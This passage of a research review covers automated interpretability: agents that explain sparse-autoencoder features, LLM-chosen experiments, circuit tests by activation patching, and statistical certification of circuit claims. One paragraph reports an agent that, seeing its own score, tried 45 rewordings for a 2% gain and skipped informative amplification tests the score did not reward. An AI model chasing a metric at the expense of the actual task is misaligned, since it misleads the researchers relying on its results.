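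| Model | Layer | Generative: Neuronpedia | Generative: SAGE | Predictive: Neuronpedia | Predictive: SAGE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20b | 3 | 0.26 | 0.59 | 0.62 | 0.80 |
| GPT-OSS-20b | 7 | 0.57 | 0.77 | 0.60 | 0.71 |
| GPT-OSS-20b | 11 | 0.30 | 0.52 | 0.67 | 0.71 |
| GPT-OSS-20b | 23 | 0.12 | 0.67 | 0.52 | 0.68 |
| Qwen3-4b | 3 | 0.22 | 0.54 | 0.68 | 0.72 |
| Qwen3-4b | 7 | 0.25 | 0.54 | 0.64 | 0.66 |
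| Qwen3-4b | 11 | 0.12 | 0.23 | 0.65 | 0.65 |
| Qwen3-4b | 23 | 0.09 | 0.28 | 0.65 | 0.67 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 3 | 0.75 | 0.97 | 0.68 | 0.83 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 7 | 0.30 | 0.80 | 0.65 | 0.70 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 11 | 0.36 | 0.56 | 0.70 | 0.74 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 23 | 0.28 | 0.56 | 0.64 | 0.67 |

Averaged over the 12 rows, generative accuracy rose from 0.30 to 0.59, but predictive accuracy rose only from 0.64 to 0.71. Each row covers just ten features, so the size of the gap in any one row is uncertain, but SAGE had the higher generative accuracy in all 12.

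Starting with more explanations helped little. In a separate test, predictive accuracy rose from 0.648 with five initial explanations to 0.664 with ten and 0.667 with 15. Han and colleagues call ten the default in that test, although they say the main experiments used four.

### When a positive test discriminates

SAGE's designer writes each text as a positive test, meaning an input on which the favoured explanation predicts that the feature will fire. Such a test can refute the explanation if the feature doesn't fire. It can separate the explanation from a rival only if the rival predicts a different response to the same text.

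For example, Neuronpedia described feature 121075 in GPT-OSS-20b as responding to land-based contexts such as habitats and animals, while SAGE described it as responding to the word "terrestrial" and fragments of it. The texts below are invented.

| Text | Land-based contexts | The word "terrestrial" |
|---|---|---|
| "Terrestrial animals breathe air" | active | active |
| "Camels live in the desert" | active | inactive |
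| "The channel ended its terrestrial broadcasts" | inactive | active |

The first text is a positive test of both explanations, so it can't help choose between them. Each of the other two is a positive test of only one explanation, so either would help.

Positive tests, in which the agent writes texts that fit its favoured explanation, work well when that explanation is too broad. Varied examples of negative contractions will soon include "won't", and varied examples of locks will include a door lock. Neither activated the feature in question, so both explanations failed. Positive tests work badly when the explanation is too narrow. If a feature fires on every negative contraction but the agent's explanation is "the word 'can't'", every text that fits the explanation will activate the feature, however many the agent tries.

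Keeping several explanations under consideration partly solves this. If "negative contractions" is also among the four, the designer will eventually write a "won't" text for it, and the result is also evidence about "can't". But this only works if the list includes a suitable rival and the designer picks a text that the other explanations don't cover. Even the confirmation-first rule in Guo's simulations selected experiments for which the favoured explanation and its rivals predicted different results, and SAGE has no rule for choosing such experiments.

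Generative accuracy, like SIEVE's activation rate, relies only on positive tests, so it too can miss that an explanation is too narrow. SAGE also keeps explanations whose texts activate the feature, so it selects for high generative accuracy. The gain is still informative. At layer 23 of GPT-OSS-20b, only 12% of the sentences written from Neuronpedia's descriptions strongly activated the feature, so many of those descriptions must have been wrong or much too broad. Predictive accuracy fell in none of the 12 comparisons, which is some evidence that SAGE's explanations did not become too narrow, since an explanation that was too narrow would miss activations in the other texts.

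Negative tests, where the explanation predicts no response, can reveal that an explanation is too narrow, provided they are similar to the positive ones. Marin-Llobet and Ferrando (2026), in *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents*, built an agent that writes 12 texts predicted to activate a feature and 12 matched texts predicted not to. It revises its explanation up to four times and ranks all versions on seven measures. A revised version ranked first for 64% of features with GPT-4o mini, 79% with Gemini 2.5 Pro and 83% with Claude 4 Sonnet.

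These figures make revision look more helpful than it is, because four revisions compete with one original. If all five explanations were equally good, a revision would still come first 80% of the time, which is about what happened with Gemini and Claude. With GPT-4o mini, the original came first more often than any single revision did.

### Break tests without a better score

In a project for SPAR, a research programme in AI safety, Parkhamchuk and Payne built an agent with a wider choice of tests, but it did no better than one-shot explanation. Their 2026 post starts by examining Delphi, EleutherAI's widely used library for one-shot explanation. They manually checked its explanations of the first 50 features of an SAE for Gemma 2 2B against five criteria, including coverage, brevity and clear limits, and 19 (38%) failed.

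| Problem | Explanations |
|---|---|
| Too broad or too narrow | 7 |
| Described the input, although the feature mainly predicts the next word | 7 |
| Unclear or too long | 3 |
| Factually wrong | 2 |

One wrong explanation described a feature as detecting "short substrings" when it fired on tokens ending in "u". One overlong explanation used 89 words for what Parkhamchuk and Payne could say in 14. Because the sample had only 50 features, the failure rate for the whole SAE could plausibly be from about 26% to 52%. The rate also depends on Parkhamchuk and Payne's own standards, which count an accurate but unreadable explanation as a failure.

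Their agent ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small and cheap model. It could sample texts from the whole activation range, amplify a feature to see how the model's output changed, and score its own explanation. It also had four ways to test one:

- **Positive tests** use texts that should activate the feature.
- **Negative tests** use texts that should not. For a feature about recorded evidence, the agent wrote sentences about music videos to check whether the word "video" was enough.
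- **Contrastive pairs** are two texts that differ only in the element that the explanation says matters.
- **Break tests** are texts written to prove the current explanation wrong.

Parkhamchuk and Payne compared the agent with Delphi and with human interpretability researchers on 27 features. The researchers wrote their explanations using Neuronpedia, their own test prompts and amplification. Claude Haiku 4.5 was the judge.

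| Explanations from | Detection | Fuzzing | Embedding score | Average | Best on |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delphi, one-shot | 85.1% | 78.8% | 87.5% | 83.8% | 13 features |
| Agent | 80.9% | 76.5% | 87.5% | 81.6% | 13 features |
| Human experts | 58.0% | 58.9% | 85.9% | 67.6% | 1 feature |

Parkhamchuk and Payne think the scoring penalises precise explanations. The experts' explanations allowed for weak activations and exceptions, and the judge had trouble applying these qualifications. For one feature, Delphi's explanation was the phrase "so far", while the experts wrote that it fires on parts of "so far", "thus far" and "to date". Delphi's explanation scored 97.5% on detection, and the experts' scored 59%.

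This example supports their view. Both explanations predict activation on any text with "so far", so they can disagree only about texts with "thus far" or "to date". For the experts' version to lose nearly 40 points because it was wrong, the test would need many such texts on which the feature was inactive, which is unlikely. The judge probably misapplied the longer wording. Testing the feature on a few sentences with "thus far" and "to date" would show directly which explanation is right, but a typical test set rarely includes any.

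Parkhamchuk and Payne call the experts' explanations better by the five criteria, but the experts had set out to meet those criteria, so their explanations may not be better in other respects. One explanation scored only 30.5% on detection, well below chance, though manual tests had supported it. Having people or a stronger judge apply the same explanations would help to show how much of the gap is due to the judge.

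They also suggest that the SAE features themselves limit the scores, because many have no clean one-sentence description. The best score that any method reached averaged 91.6% for the five features most concentrated on a single token and 76.7% for the five most diffuse, which is consistent with such a limit. The experts' results are weaker support for it. Their explanations scored 14 to 16 points lower than the others, whereas good explanations that had reached a shared limit should all score about the same.

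The agent could see its score, which changed its behaviour. In one run, it tested four theories in five rounds, then tried 45 rewordings of the explanation for a gain of 2%. Amplifying a feature is the best way to recognise whether it mainly predicts the next word, but the agent seldom did this because the scores didn't reward such findings. Both Delphi and the agent did worse than a simple script that tried several styles of explanation and kept the highest-scoring one.

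The agent cost between $0.39 and $1.70 per feature. At that rate, explaining all 16,000 features of this SAE would cost roughly $6,000 to $27,000, whereas Paulo and colleagues estimate about $200 for a million one-shot explanations. Failed runs add to the cost. *Beyond Top Activations* (2025) reran MAIA with a newer model, and about 30 neurons got no description on the first attempt. *AnyBottle* (2026) describes agents like MAIA as impractical for thousands of SAE features but affordable for a handful of selected concepts.

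### Why SAGE gained and the SPAR agent did not

Much of the difference comes from what the two studies measured. SAGE's large gains are in generative accuracy, which Parkhamchuk and Payne did not use. The results are closer on how well explanations predict activations, which both studies measured. The most similar tests used Gemma 2 2B with 16,000 features, where SAGE raised predictive accuracy from 0.64 to 0.67 at layer 23, and the SPAR agent averaged 2.2 points below Delphi at layer 20. These results hardly conflict, since the studies used different scores and tested few features, ten in one and 27 in the other.

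The models also differed. GPT-5 is much stronger than Claude Haiku 4.5, and a stronger model may write better tests as well as better explanations. In the SPAR study, Haiku was also the judge, so it might have missed what made one explanation more precise than another.

The feedback the agents received is another possible cause. SAGE's agents saw activations, so to succeed they had to write texts that excited the feature. The SPAR agent also saw detection and fuzzing scores, and Parkhamchuk and Payne report that it drifted towards Delphi's style as they revised its instructions. The two studies can't separate these causes. Scoring both agents' explanations on the same features, with generated sentences and close negatives, would at least remove the difference in measures.

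### Choosing the next experiment

Unlike these studies, *Beyond Accuracy* (Kuroki, Mansouri and Schwaller, November 2026) directly measures whether a language model picks informative tests. It uses a problem much like Box and Hill's, in which an agent has to find which of 20 known mechanisms governs a simulated chemical reaction. In each of five rounds, the agent sets the starting amounts of the substrate (the starting material), the product and the catalyst. A program simulates the reaction, fits all 20 mechanisms to the noisy data so far and reports how well each one fits. The agent only has to interpret the fits and choose the next experiment.

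Kuroki and colleagues tested ten language models on up to 200 reactions. One baseline spread its five experiments evenly over the possible settings. Another, Bayesian optimisation, used earlier rounds to find which settings tended to reduce uncertainty, but had no information about the mechanisms.

| Result after five rounds | Models |
|---|---|
| Better than both baselines | Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Opus 4.7 |
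| About equal to evenly spread experiments, the stronger baseline | GPT-5.4, DeepSeek V3.2 |
| Closer to Bayesian optimisation | GPT-4o, Claude 4.5 Haiku, Llama 4 Maverick, Mistral Large 3 |
| Worse than both | Qwen3-32B |

A program that estimated the expected information gain of each candidate experiment did better than every language model, but it had the advantage of being able to simulate all the mechanisms before choosing. Claude 4.5 Haiku, the model in the SPAR agent, did no better here than a fixed plan that ignores every result. This is consistent with the idea that the choice of model limited that agent's performance.

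Kuroki and colleagues also had two language models grade the agents' written reasoning. Nearly all the agents updated their beliefs correctly, and most could say how the remaining mechanisms differed, but the weaker ones had trouble designing an experiment to test those differences. In one case, two agents had narrowed the possibilities to the same few mechanisms, one of which needs a second substrate molecule. One agent proposed running the reaction with very little substrate, which should slow or stall that mechanism and leave the others running. The other agent wanted to tell reversible from irreversible activation of the catalyst, but it proposed adding product, which doesn't directly test that difference. It also did not say clearly what result to expect under each mechanism.

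Across the ten models, grades for experiment design had a rank correlation of 0.92 with success at finding the mechanism. The grades reflect how convincing a plan sounds, not how much the experiment revealed. Two chemists checked a sample of the grades. One agreed closely with them, but the other's level of agreement was too uncertain to be strong evidence. Instructing the models to go through the reasoning steps explicitly led to higher grades for making predictions but did not clearly improve accuracy. The changes in accuracy ranged from −5.5 to +4.5 percentage points, and none was statistically distinguishable from zero. Telling an agent to write discriminating tests may therefore not be enough to make it write them.

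An alternative is to let the language model propose explanations and leave the choice of experiment to a calculation. Yuh, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Model Discovery with Language Models*, did this in October 2026 for scientific formulas. Claude Opus 5.5 suggests formulas, and a numerical program fits their parameters, computes each formula's probability and picks the next experiment by maximising

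EIG = I(result; formula) + I(result; parameters | formula)

where I is mutual information. The first term favours experiments that separate the formulas, and the second favours those that pin down a formula's parameters. The program then sends the probabilities and the remaining errors back to Claude, which can suggest new formulas. This loosens the main restriction of Box and Hill's method, in which the true model has to be on the list from the start. In one example, the true formula, 1 − e^(−kx), was missing at first and entered the list after nine observations.

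On four sets of simulated problems, the method ended with lower prediction errors than agents that relied more on the language model. To check which parts of the work the program does better, Yuh and colleagues then gave Claude and the program the same 20 randomly chosen observations and the same 12 candidate formulas, including the true one.

| Division of work | Prediction error, relative to the first row | True formula chosen |
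|---|---|---|
| Claude predicts results directly | 1.00 | – |
| Claude chooses the formula and its parameters | 0.61 | 79.3% |
| Claude chooses the formula, the program fits it | 0.37 | 79.3% |
| The program chooses and fits the formula | 0.21 | 84.8% |

Claude picked the true formula more often than the program on modified physical laws (90.0% against 78.6%), but less often on a set of ecological and statistical problems (18.5% against 63.0%). A separate comparison on two of the problem sets tested only the choice of experiment. Maximising both terms together gave a lower final error than maximising either term alone or choosing experiments at random, though on one set the alternatives nearly caught up.

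This division of work is easy with formulas, because a program can compute what each one predicts. A verbal explanation needs a simulator to make the predictions, and the SPAR results suggest that its predictions can be badly wrong when an explanation contains qualifications.

### From a hypothesis to a sound test

Agents that study circuits, sets of internal components claimed to carry out a particular computation, show a similar weakness in their tests. In June 2026, Khan, Kohli and colleagues tested an agent on 84 small networks with known circuits (*Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?*, 2026). The agent observes each component's activity, proposes what the component does, and then plans and codes an intervention to test the proposal. If the test fails, the agent can propose another hypothesis, up to three in total.

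On a sample of 17 components, human raters found that the three strongest models' hypotheses nearly always followed from the observations. The raters also graded each test plan from 0 to 2 for whether it would support or refute the hypothesis.

| Model | Soundness of test plans | Code that ran without errors | Circuit's task described correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 1.71 | 52% | 63% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.41 | 80% | 83% |
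| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.24 | 93% | 75% |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B | 0.71 | 62% | 25% |

GPT-5.4 planned the best tests but often failed to run them, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 ran its tests more reliably but planned them less well. One flawed plan was meant to test whether a component in a network that flags spam words combines information from earlier words. The plan was to disable part of the component and see whether performance dropped. Performance would drop if the component helped detect spam in any way, so a drop could not support the specific claim about earlier words. A better plan, for a component thought to mark the letter "x", was to swap the component's activity between "x" and other letters and check whether the output changed as if the letters themselves had been swapped.

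Removing the testing stage lowered the share of correctly described tasks by 14 percentage points for Gemini, 10 for Claude, 3 for GPT-5.4 and 1 for Qwen. Testing mostly helped the models that could both plan and run the tests.

Khan and colleagues also gave 31 of the circuits to Claude Code, a general-purpose coding agent, without the fixed sequence of steps. It intervened on the network in only 15 cases. In 12 it relied on observation, and in four it worked out the task from the sample inputs and outputs without loading the network. Its descriptions of the tasks were still correct as often as the structured agent's, so grading only the final answers would not have revealed that 16 of them had no causal test behind them.

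### Predicting an experiment from activations

An agent could skip some experiments if it could predict their results by reading a model's activations. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues tested this at Anthropic in August 2026, in *Would This Change Your Answer?*. Their system, CHIVE, looks for unexpected behaviour in a language model's responses and investigates each case with 5 to 15 edits to the prompt. For example, one explanation for a model's coding error was that misleading parameter names had caused it. If so, renaming the parameters should make the error rarer. CHIVE makes such an edit, samples new responses and measures how often the error still occurs.

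Karvonen and colleagues then used the measured results to set a prediction task. Claude Opus 4.8 saw the original exchange and one proposed edit, and estimated the probability that the edit would change the behaviour. In some conditions, it could also make five calls to a tool that reads the target model's activations:

- an SAE;
- an activation oracle, a model trained to answer questions about another model's activations;
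- a natural-language autoencoder, which translates activations into text.

None of the tools gave better results than reading the exchange alone. This held for two target models and three families of predictor, even after several attempts to get the agents to use the tools better.

The tools did help in some cases. In the coding example, the natural-language autoencoder's output described the model as probably generating a random integer between a minimum and a maximum, which pointed to the parameter names as the cause. In other cases, the output misled the agent or left out what it needed. It usually described the part of the prompt in question and the behaviour, both of which the agent could already see, but almost never indicated whether one caused the other. Similarly, a label such as "function parameters" on an active feature can be accurate without showing whether different parameter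 names would have prevented the error.

Karvonen and colleagues caution that most of these behaviours were simple, and that researchers often use such tools for other questions, such as whether a model knew it was concealing something. The tools may be more useful for those questions, because editing the prompt would not answer them. For the behaviours in this study, anyone who could sample from the model could find the answer by editing the prompt.

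## Adaptive interventions that certify claims about circuits

Knowing what excites a unit does not show whether the rest of the network uses the unit's activity. Claims about circuits concern that use. One such claim is that certain components identify which of two people received a drink. To test it, researchers change the activity of those components and observe the output, so they must choose an intervention as well as an input.

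More ordinary text can't generally replace interventions, as Guo, Li and Chen (2026) show in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* Ordinary prompts move a model's internal activity in some directions and not in others. Two explanations of the model can agree about all naturally occurring activity and still predict opposite effects from pushing the activity in a direction that never occurs naturally. For example, Google's Gemma 2 9B completes "In Turkey, people commonly speak" with "Turkish" with a probability of 34.9%. A method based only on activations selected 39 sparse autoencoder features for this kind of task. Setting its top-ranked feature to zero hardly changed the probability, while setting the 23rd to zero raised it to 40.3%.

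Guo, Li and Chen picked that example afterwards because it shows the contrast, but their wider results agree. When they set single features to zero in four models, predictions from correlations got the direction of the change right in 17–35% of cases. Predictions from the network's own gradients, which measure how sensitive the output is to each internal change, were right in 91–97%. (A coin toss would get 50%. The correlations probably did worse because they often predicted no change at all.)

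### Swapping activity between two prompts

GPT-2 small completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". If Mary gives the drink instead, it answers "John". The model has 144 attention heads, components that copy information from earlier tokens to later ones. Suppose a researcher thinks three of them carry the information that decides the answer. The rival explanation is that these heads respond to names but don't affect the choice.

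| Test | Heads carry the answer | Heads only respond to names |
|---|---|---|
| John gives the drink | "Mary" | "Mary" |
| Mary gives the drink | "John" | "John" |
| John gives the drink, but the three heads have their outputs from the other prompt | "John" | "Mary" |

The last row is an interchange intervention. The researcher runs the model on one prompt (the base) while replacing the chosen components' activations with those from another prompt (the donor), and checks whether the answer changes to the donor's. The same swap works for SAE features. In an example from *Evaluating Open-Source Sparse Autoencoders* (2024), if a set of features encodes that Toronto is in Canada, setting those features to their values for Tokyo should make the model place Toronto in Japan.

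This kind of swap is more commonly called activation patching. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) describes it as three runs: one on a clean prompt, one on a corrupted prompt that lacks the relevant information, and one in which a component's activity comes from the other run. Restoring clean activity in the corrupted run tests whether the component is sufficient for the behaviour, and putting corrupted activity into the clean run tests whether it is necessary.

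Researchers often report the result as the share of the behaviour that returns:

recovery = (patched − corrupted) / (clean − corrupted)

Each term is a score for the behaviour, such as the model's preference for "Mary" over "John". If the preference is 3 on the clean prompt, −1 on the corrupted prompt and 2 after patching, the recovery is 3/4.

### The price of a claim

A single swap may succeed by luck or because of a quirk of the sentence, so a claim about a circuit needs many swaps. *Same behavior, different mechanism* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) works out how many are needed for claims such as "some set of at most three heads makes the swap succeed more than 90% of the time". A certificate is a rule for when to announce such a claim. If the claim is false, the probability of ever announcing it under this rule is at most α, however the network works and however long the experiment runs.

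The number of trials depends on the information distance D*. Suppose the experimenter can choose among several interventions a and spends a share wₐ of the trials on each. Then

D* = the maximum over w of the minimum over false cases of Σ wₐ KL(true ‖ false case)

A "false case" is any mechanism that would make the claim false, and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the distributions of results that the true mechanism and the false case would produce under intervention a. For each way of dividing the trials among interventions, one false case is hardest to distinguish from the truth. D* is the information per trial against that case under the best division. Chernoff's rule for choosing experiments also aims to maximize this information.

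Any certificate that is sure to announce a true claim eventually needs, on average, at least

log(1/α) / D* trials.

For α = 0.05, the evidence against the nearest false case has to reach log(1/α) = log 20, or 3.0 nats. Each intervention adds at most D* on average, so if D* is 0.01 nats, the experiment needs at least about 300 interventions (3.0/0.01).

One of their test cases comes close to this number. A recurrent network with six hidden units reads a string of zeros and ones and outputs whether the count of ones is odd or even. The claim is that some set of at most three hidden units makes the swap succeed more than 90% of the time. When the best set succeeds 94% of the time, D* is 0.0102 nats.

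| Success rate of the best set | Lower bound on interventions | Median number needed |
|---|---|---|
| 94% | 293 | 1,280 |
| 92% | 1,260 | 5,810 |
| 91% | 5,230 | 22,500 |
| 90.5% | 21,200 | 83,700 |
| 90.25% | 85,600 | 328,000 |

For a threshold τ and a small gap Δ to that threshold, D* is about Δ²/[2τ(1 − τ)], so halving the gap roughly quadruples the number of interventions needed.

The table uses a test suited to the wording of the claim, which is true if at least one of the network's 42 sets of at most three units works. For each set, He and colleagues compute a number that measures the evidence that its success rate is above the threshold. They average the 42 numbers and certify the claim when the average reaches 20, so one set with a value of 840 is enough, whatever the other values are. A more obvious test multiplies the 42 numbers, so every set that falls short lowers the product.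 On the same data, that test needed 5,840 interventions instead of 1,280 in the easiest case, and 16 times as many in the hardest.

### How an adaptive experiment approaches the bound

The best division of trials depends on how the network works, which the experimenter doesn't know in advance. He et al. prove that the experimenter can learn the best division during the experiment. After each trial, their procedure estimates the mechanism from the data, computes the best division for that estimate, and usually draws the next intervention from it. It picks the rest at random, in case the early estimates are wrong. The random share shrinks slowly and is still 10% after 10,000 trials. Paninski recommended random trials for recordings of neurons for much the same reason.

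In a simulated example, four sets of components succeed 75%, 60%, 40% and 10% of the time, and the claim is that none of them reaches 90%. The 75% set is the hardest to distinguish from a set that succeeds 90% of the time, so the best plan allocates 68% of the trials to it and only 4% to the weakest set. With a D* of 0.0627, the lower bound on the expected number of trials at α = 0.05 is about 48. The adaptive procedure needed about 220 trials on average, and splitting the trials equally took about 530.

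The procedure reaches the bound only as α approaches zero. In this example, it came within 7% of the bound when log(1/α) was 3,000, an error probability far smaller than any experimenter would ask for. At ordinary error levels, it improved on an equal split by a factor of about 2.4. The bound is better used as a rough guide to the budget than as a forecast.

### When no amount of data helps

If D* is zero, then even when the claim is true, cases where it is false can produce identical or arbitrarily close results under every available intervention. Any certificate therefore has a probability of at most α of confirming the claim, however large the sample.

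He and colleagues constructed an exact example from two networks of four noisy units. In one, every unit takes input from the other three, while in the other, the units form a chain in which each copies the one before. Two steps after the input, both networks output the input's value with probability 57.8%, whatever state the other units started in. Experimenters who only set the input and read the output at that moment therefore cannot tell the networks apart, however many trials they run. Also recording one unit in the middle gives odds of 20 to 1 after about 17 trials, and recording all four units reaches the same odds in about four.

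Unrecorded units can also hide a difference between explanations. In one five-unit network, recordings of the three visible units depend on the two hidden ones only through the product of their reliabilities, which range from 0 (noise) to 1 (perfect). Reliabilities of 0.8 and 0.4 look the same in the recordings as 0.64 and 0.5, since both products are 0.32. Setting one hidden unit directly distinguishes the two cases, which longer recordings can't do.

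A third case can occur without hidden parts. If a set of heads succeeds exactly 90% of the time, no experiment can certify whether its success rate is below 90% or at least 90%. Researchers can avoid this only by changing the threshold.

### Equal accuracy, different circuits

He and colleagues trained 30 recurrent networks on the odd-or-even task, and all reached 100% accuracy. The smallest set of hidden units that passed the 90% threshold had two units in ten networks, three units in 19 networks and four units in one network. They then used the sentences about Mary and John to compare GPT-2 small with five models of the same design that differed from one another only in random seed. All six models were at least 98.9% accurate, but GPT-2 small needed three heads and each of the other five needed two.

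A count like this depends on the threshold. GPT-2 small's three heads succeed 90.5% of the time, so a threshold of 91% would have changed the answer to four. Because the success rate is so close to the threshold, certifying the claim took a median of 93,916 interventions, compared with 391 for the same kind of claim about a model whose best pair of heads succeeds 97.5% of the time. At a threshold of 95%, the count for one of the models went from two heads to three and back late in training, while its accuracy stayed at 98.5% or more.

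Different circuits may also do the same thing. Bayat Makou and colleagues extracted 75 circuits for a simple copying task from five language models, using tokens of different frequencies. The circuits had different connections, but connections found with rare tokens also helped with common ones, and vice versa. In all but the smallest model, a core shared by most frequency groups achieved at least 99% of the circuits' performance. Repeated searches with the same kind of token also returned different circuits, so much of the variation between circuits came from the search.

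Search noise can't explain the difference between GPT-2 small and its five counterparts, because He and colleagues tested every head and all 10,296 pairs of heads in each model. The models do differ in how many heads carry the answer at the last token, but counting heads doesn't show whether they also use different algorithms.

### Claims registered in advance

Agents that explain circuits often planned tests that couldn't support their hypotheses. To guard against loose testing, He and colleagues fixed each claim and its expected cost before testing it. They studied seven language models with 0.4 to 7.6 billion parameters on up to three tasks: sentences about who received something, capitals of countries, and multiple-choice questions.

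1. Search for small sets of heads that seem to carry the answer, and estimate their success rates on a few thousand further pairs of prompts.
2. Write down the claims, the candidate sets and the predicted number of interventions.
3. Run swaps on newly drawn pairs of prompts until the evidence reaches the required level or the budget runs out.
4. Check each certified set on thousands of further pairs.

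They certified 220 of the 223 claims they tested, using between 32 and 45,329 interventions for each. The number of interventions fell within the predicted range for 89% of these, compared with an expected 80%, and was typically three times the theoretical bound. In the final check, every certified set scored above its threshold.

All three failures involved the smallest model and a 98% threshold. After up to 200,000 interventions per claim, the most-tested sets had succeeded between 98.04% and 98.10% of the time. If the true rate were 98.04%, the bound alone would be about 730,000 interventions.

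The researchers registered only claims that had passed in the pilot, so most were already likely to be true. The success rate of 220 out of 223 therefore does not mean that nearly all published claims about circuits are right. The live tests took about 335,000 interventions, whereas the searches and pilots took eight million, though those were faster to run because they reused stored activity.

A single working set is enough to show that at most three heads are needed, but showing that two are too few requires ruling out every pair. Ruling out all single heads at the 90% threshold took between 672 and 2,560 interventions per model. Ruling out all pairs took 110,000 to 330,000 in the models where He and colleagues tried it. The standard shortcut of measuring every candidate set on the same 100 prompts and accepting the claim if any set passes is much less safe. When a claim was false by half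 a percentage point, He and colleagues accepted it 38% of the time using this shortcut, and 16% of the time when they used 2,000 prompts.

### Interventions on which rival models disagree

He and colleagues certify a success rate without needing a list of rival explanations. *Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models* (Khanzadeh, Platnick and colleagues, 2026) starts from such a list and, citing Box and Hill, chooses interventions that distinguish between the rivals. The method keeps every candidate causal model that fits the observations. It picks an intervention for which at least two candidates predict different results, runs it and discards the candidates whose predictions were wrong. It stops when no intervention within a cost limit can distinguish between the remaining candidates. If the true model was on the list, every remaining candidate correctly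 predicts the results of all the permitted interventions, up to a small tolerance.

The test networks classified images of three coloured digits. Ink colour correlated with digit size, so a network could be accurate by reading either shape or colour. The method needed an average of 13.6 interventions per image, and its certificates were correct whenever the candidate explanations included the right one.

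The certificates could fail without warning when no candidate explanation matched the network. Some networks bypassed an internal unit that every candidate relied on, and the surviving candidates then made the same wrong predictions about the network. Twenty further interventions chosen at random refuted 69% of the certificates that covered that unit.

### Hunting for failures without distorting the average

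A researcher who finds a case where an explanation fails will want to try similar cases. This is a good way to learn what is wrong with the explanation, but failures then make up too much of the sample. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (Asiaee, 2026) offers a correction for this bias.

Suppose 90% of the interventions of interest are of a common kind on which a circuit fails 1% of the time, and 10% are of a rare kind on which it fails half the time. The true failure rate is 0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 5.9%. Suppose the researcher notices the weakness and draws half of the tests from the original distribution and half from the rare kind alone. The rare kind then makes up 55% of the tests, and their unweighted average failure rate is 28%.

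The remedy is to weight each result by the intervention's probability in the original distribution divided by its probability in the actual sample.

| Kind of intervention | Original share | Share of tests | Weight | Failure rate | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common | 90% | 45% | 2 | 1% | 0.9% |
| Rare | 10% | 55% | 0.18 | 50% | 5.0% |

The contributions again add up to 5.9%. The researcher may change the sampling after every result, as long as each choice comes before the result it applies to. Continuing to draw some tests from the original distribution keeps the weights small. If a share m of the tests comes from the search for failures, no weight can exceed 1/(1 − m), which is 2 here. If the common kind had made up only 1% of the tests, each of its results would have had a weight of 90, and a single failure among them could have dominated the average.

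The correction keeps the results of adaptive testing valid, but doesn't necessarily make it faster. Asiaee tested simplified versions of a small digit classifier by swapping some of their internal activity between images. Certifying one good simplification took 131 tests with adaptive sampling and 64 with ordinary random sampling. Showing that another simplification was poor took a median of 118 tests with the best adaptive method and 88 with random sampling. The adaptive method was faster in three of the five matched runs, but five runs are too few to settle much. The reason to use adaptive sampling here is that it collects examples of failure without biasing the estimate of the average.

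### Checking the results while the test runs

An ordinary 95% confidence interval is valid only at a single sample size fixed beforehand. If a researcher checks after every 100 interventions and stops when the result looks good, each check is another chance to be wrong, and with enough checks the interval is almost certain to miss the true value at least once. An anytime-valid sequence of intervals has a 95% chance of containing the true value at all checks together, so the researcher can check as often as they like and stop at any time.

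The simplest construction divides the 5% error probability among all possible sample sizes. The first test gets 3.0%, the second 0.76%, the third 0.34% and so on. This makes the intervals wide. For a score between 0 and 1, the margin after 2,000 tests is 0.070, compared with 0.030 if the sample size is fixed in advance.

A better construction works like a series of bets. To test whether the true average score could be m, imagine a gambler who starts with one dollar and bets on each result at odds that are fair if m is right:

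capital after n tests = the product of [1 + λ(score − m)] over all n tests

where λ is the size of the bet, which may change from test to test. If m is right, the gambler has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20 dollars. A researcher can therefore reject any m at which the capital gets that high.

Suppose a circuit scores 1 on every test and m is 0.90. With the largest bet that Asiaee allows, λ = 0.5, each test multiplies the capital by 1.05, so the capital passes 20 after 62 tests. In the experiments, an exact copy of the network took 64 tests to certify at 0.90, slightly more because the bets start small. The simple intervals needed 889 tests for the same copy, because their width depends only on the sample size, whereas the gambler's capital grows quickly when the scores hardly vary.

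| What Asiaee tested | Threshold | Tests with simple intervals | Tests with betting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digit classifier, half its units removed | 0.90 | 1,141 | 64 |
| Digit classifier, half its units removed | 0.95 | 6,888 | 252 |
| Digit classifier, units merged | 0.90 | 1,219 | 93 |
| Digit classifier, units merged | 0.95 | 9,849 | 342 |
| 13-head circuit in GPT-2 small | 0.90 | 1,875 | 102 |
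| 13-head circuit in GPT-2 small | 0.95 | more than 2,000 | 357 |

The savings are mostly between 10-fold and 30-fold over a deliberately cautious baseline that ignores the variance. They are largest for explanations that nearly always work.

### False discoveries among many features

Testing many components at once creates a separate problem. If 10,000 features have no effect and each test has a 5% chance of a false alarm, about 500 will appear to matter. *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (2025) points out that none of the usual ways of validating SAE features controls the false discovery rate, the expected share of false findings among those reported.

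*Anytime-Valid Hypothesis Testing for Sparse Autoencoder Feature Validation* (Khera, ICML workshop, 2026) combines such control with interventions. For each feature, the method compares the model's behaviour with and without the feature and keeps a running measure of evidence, called an e-value. The e-value works like the gambler's capital, in that it averages at most 1 if the feature isn't needed for the behaviour.

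A procedure called e-BH then selects the k features with the highest e-values, where k is the largest number for which all k e-values are at least K/(kα), K is the number of candidates and α is the target rate. With 89 candidates and a target of 5%, a single reported feature would need an e-value of 1,780, but if six are reported, each needs only 297. The standard Bonferroni correction, which tests each feature separately at a stricter level, would require 1,780 for every one. The e-BH guarantee holds even when the results for different features depend on one another, which is likely when they come from the same prompts.

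Khera applied the method to 89 candidate features in GPT-2 small, again using sentences like the one about Mary and John. The method identified six features, five of which have published descriptions that fit the task. Another method, which compares each feature with an artificial stand-in, identified none in the same data. The new method made no false discoveries in ten runs on an artificial task with known answers.

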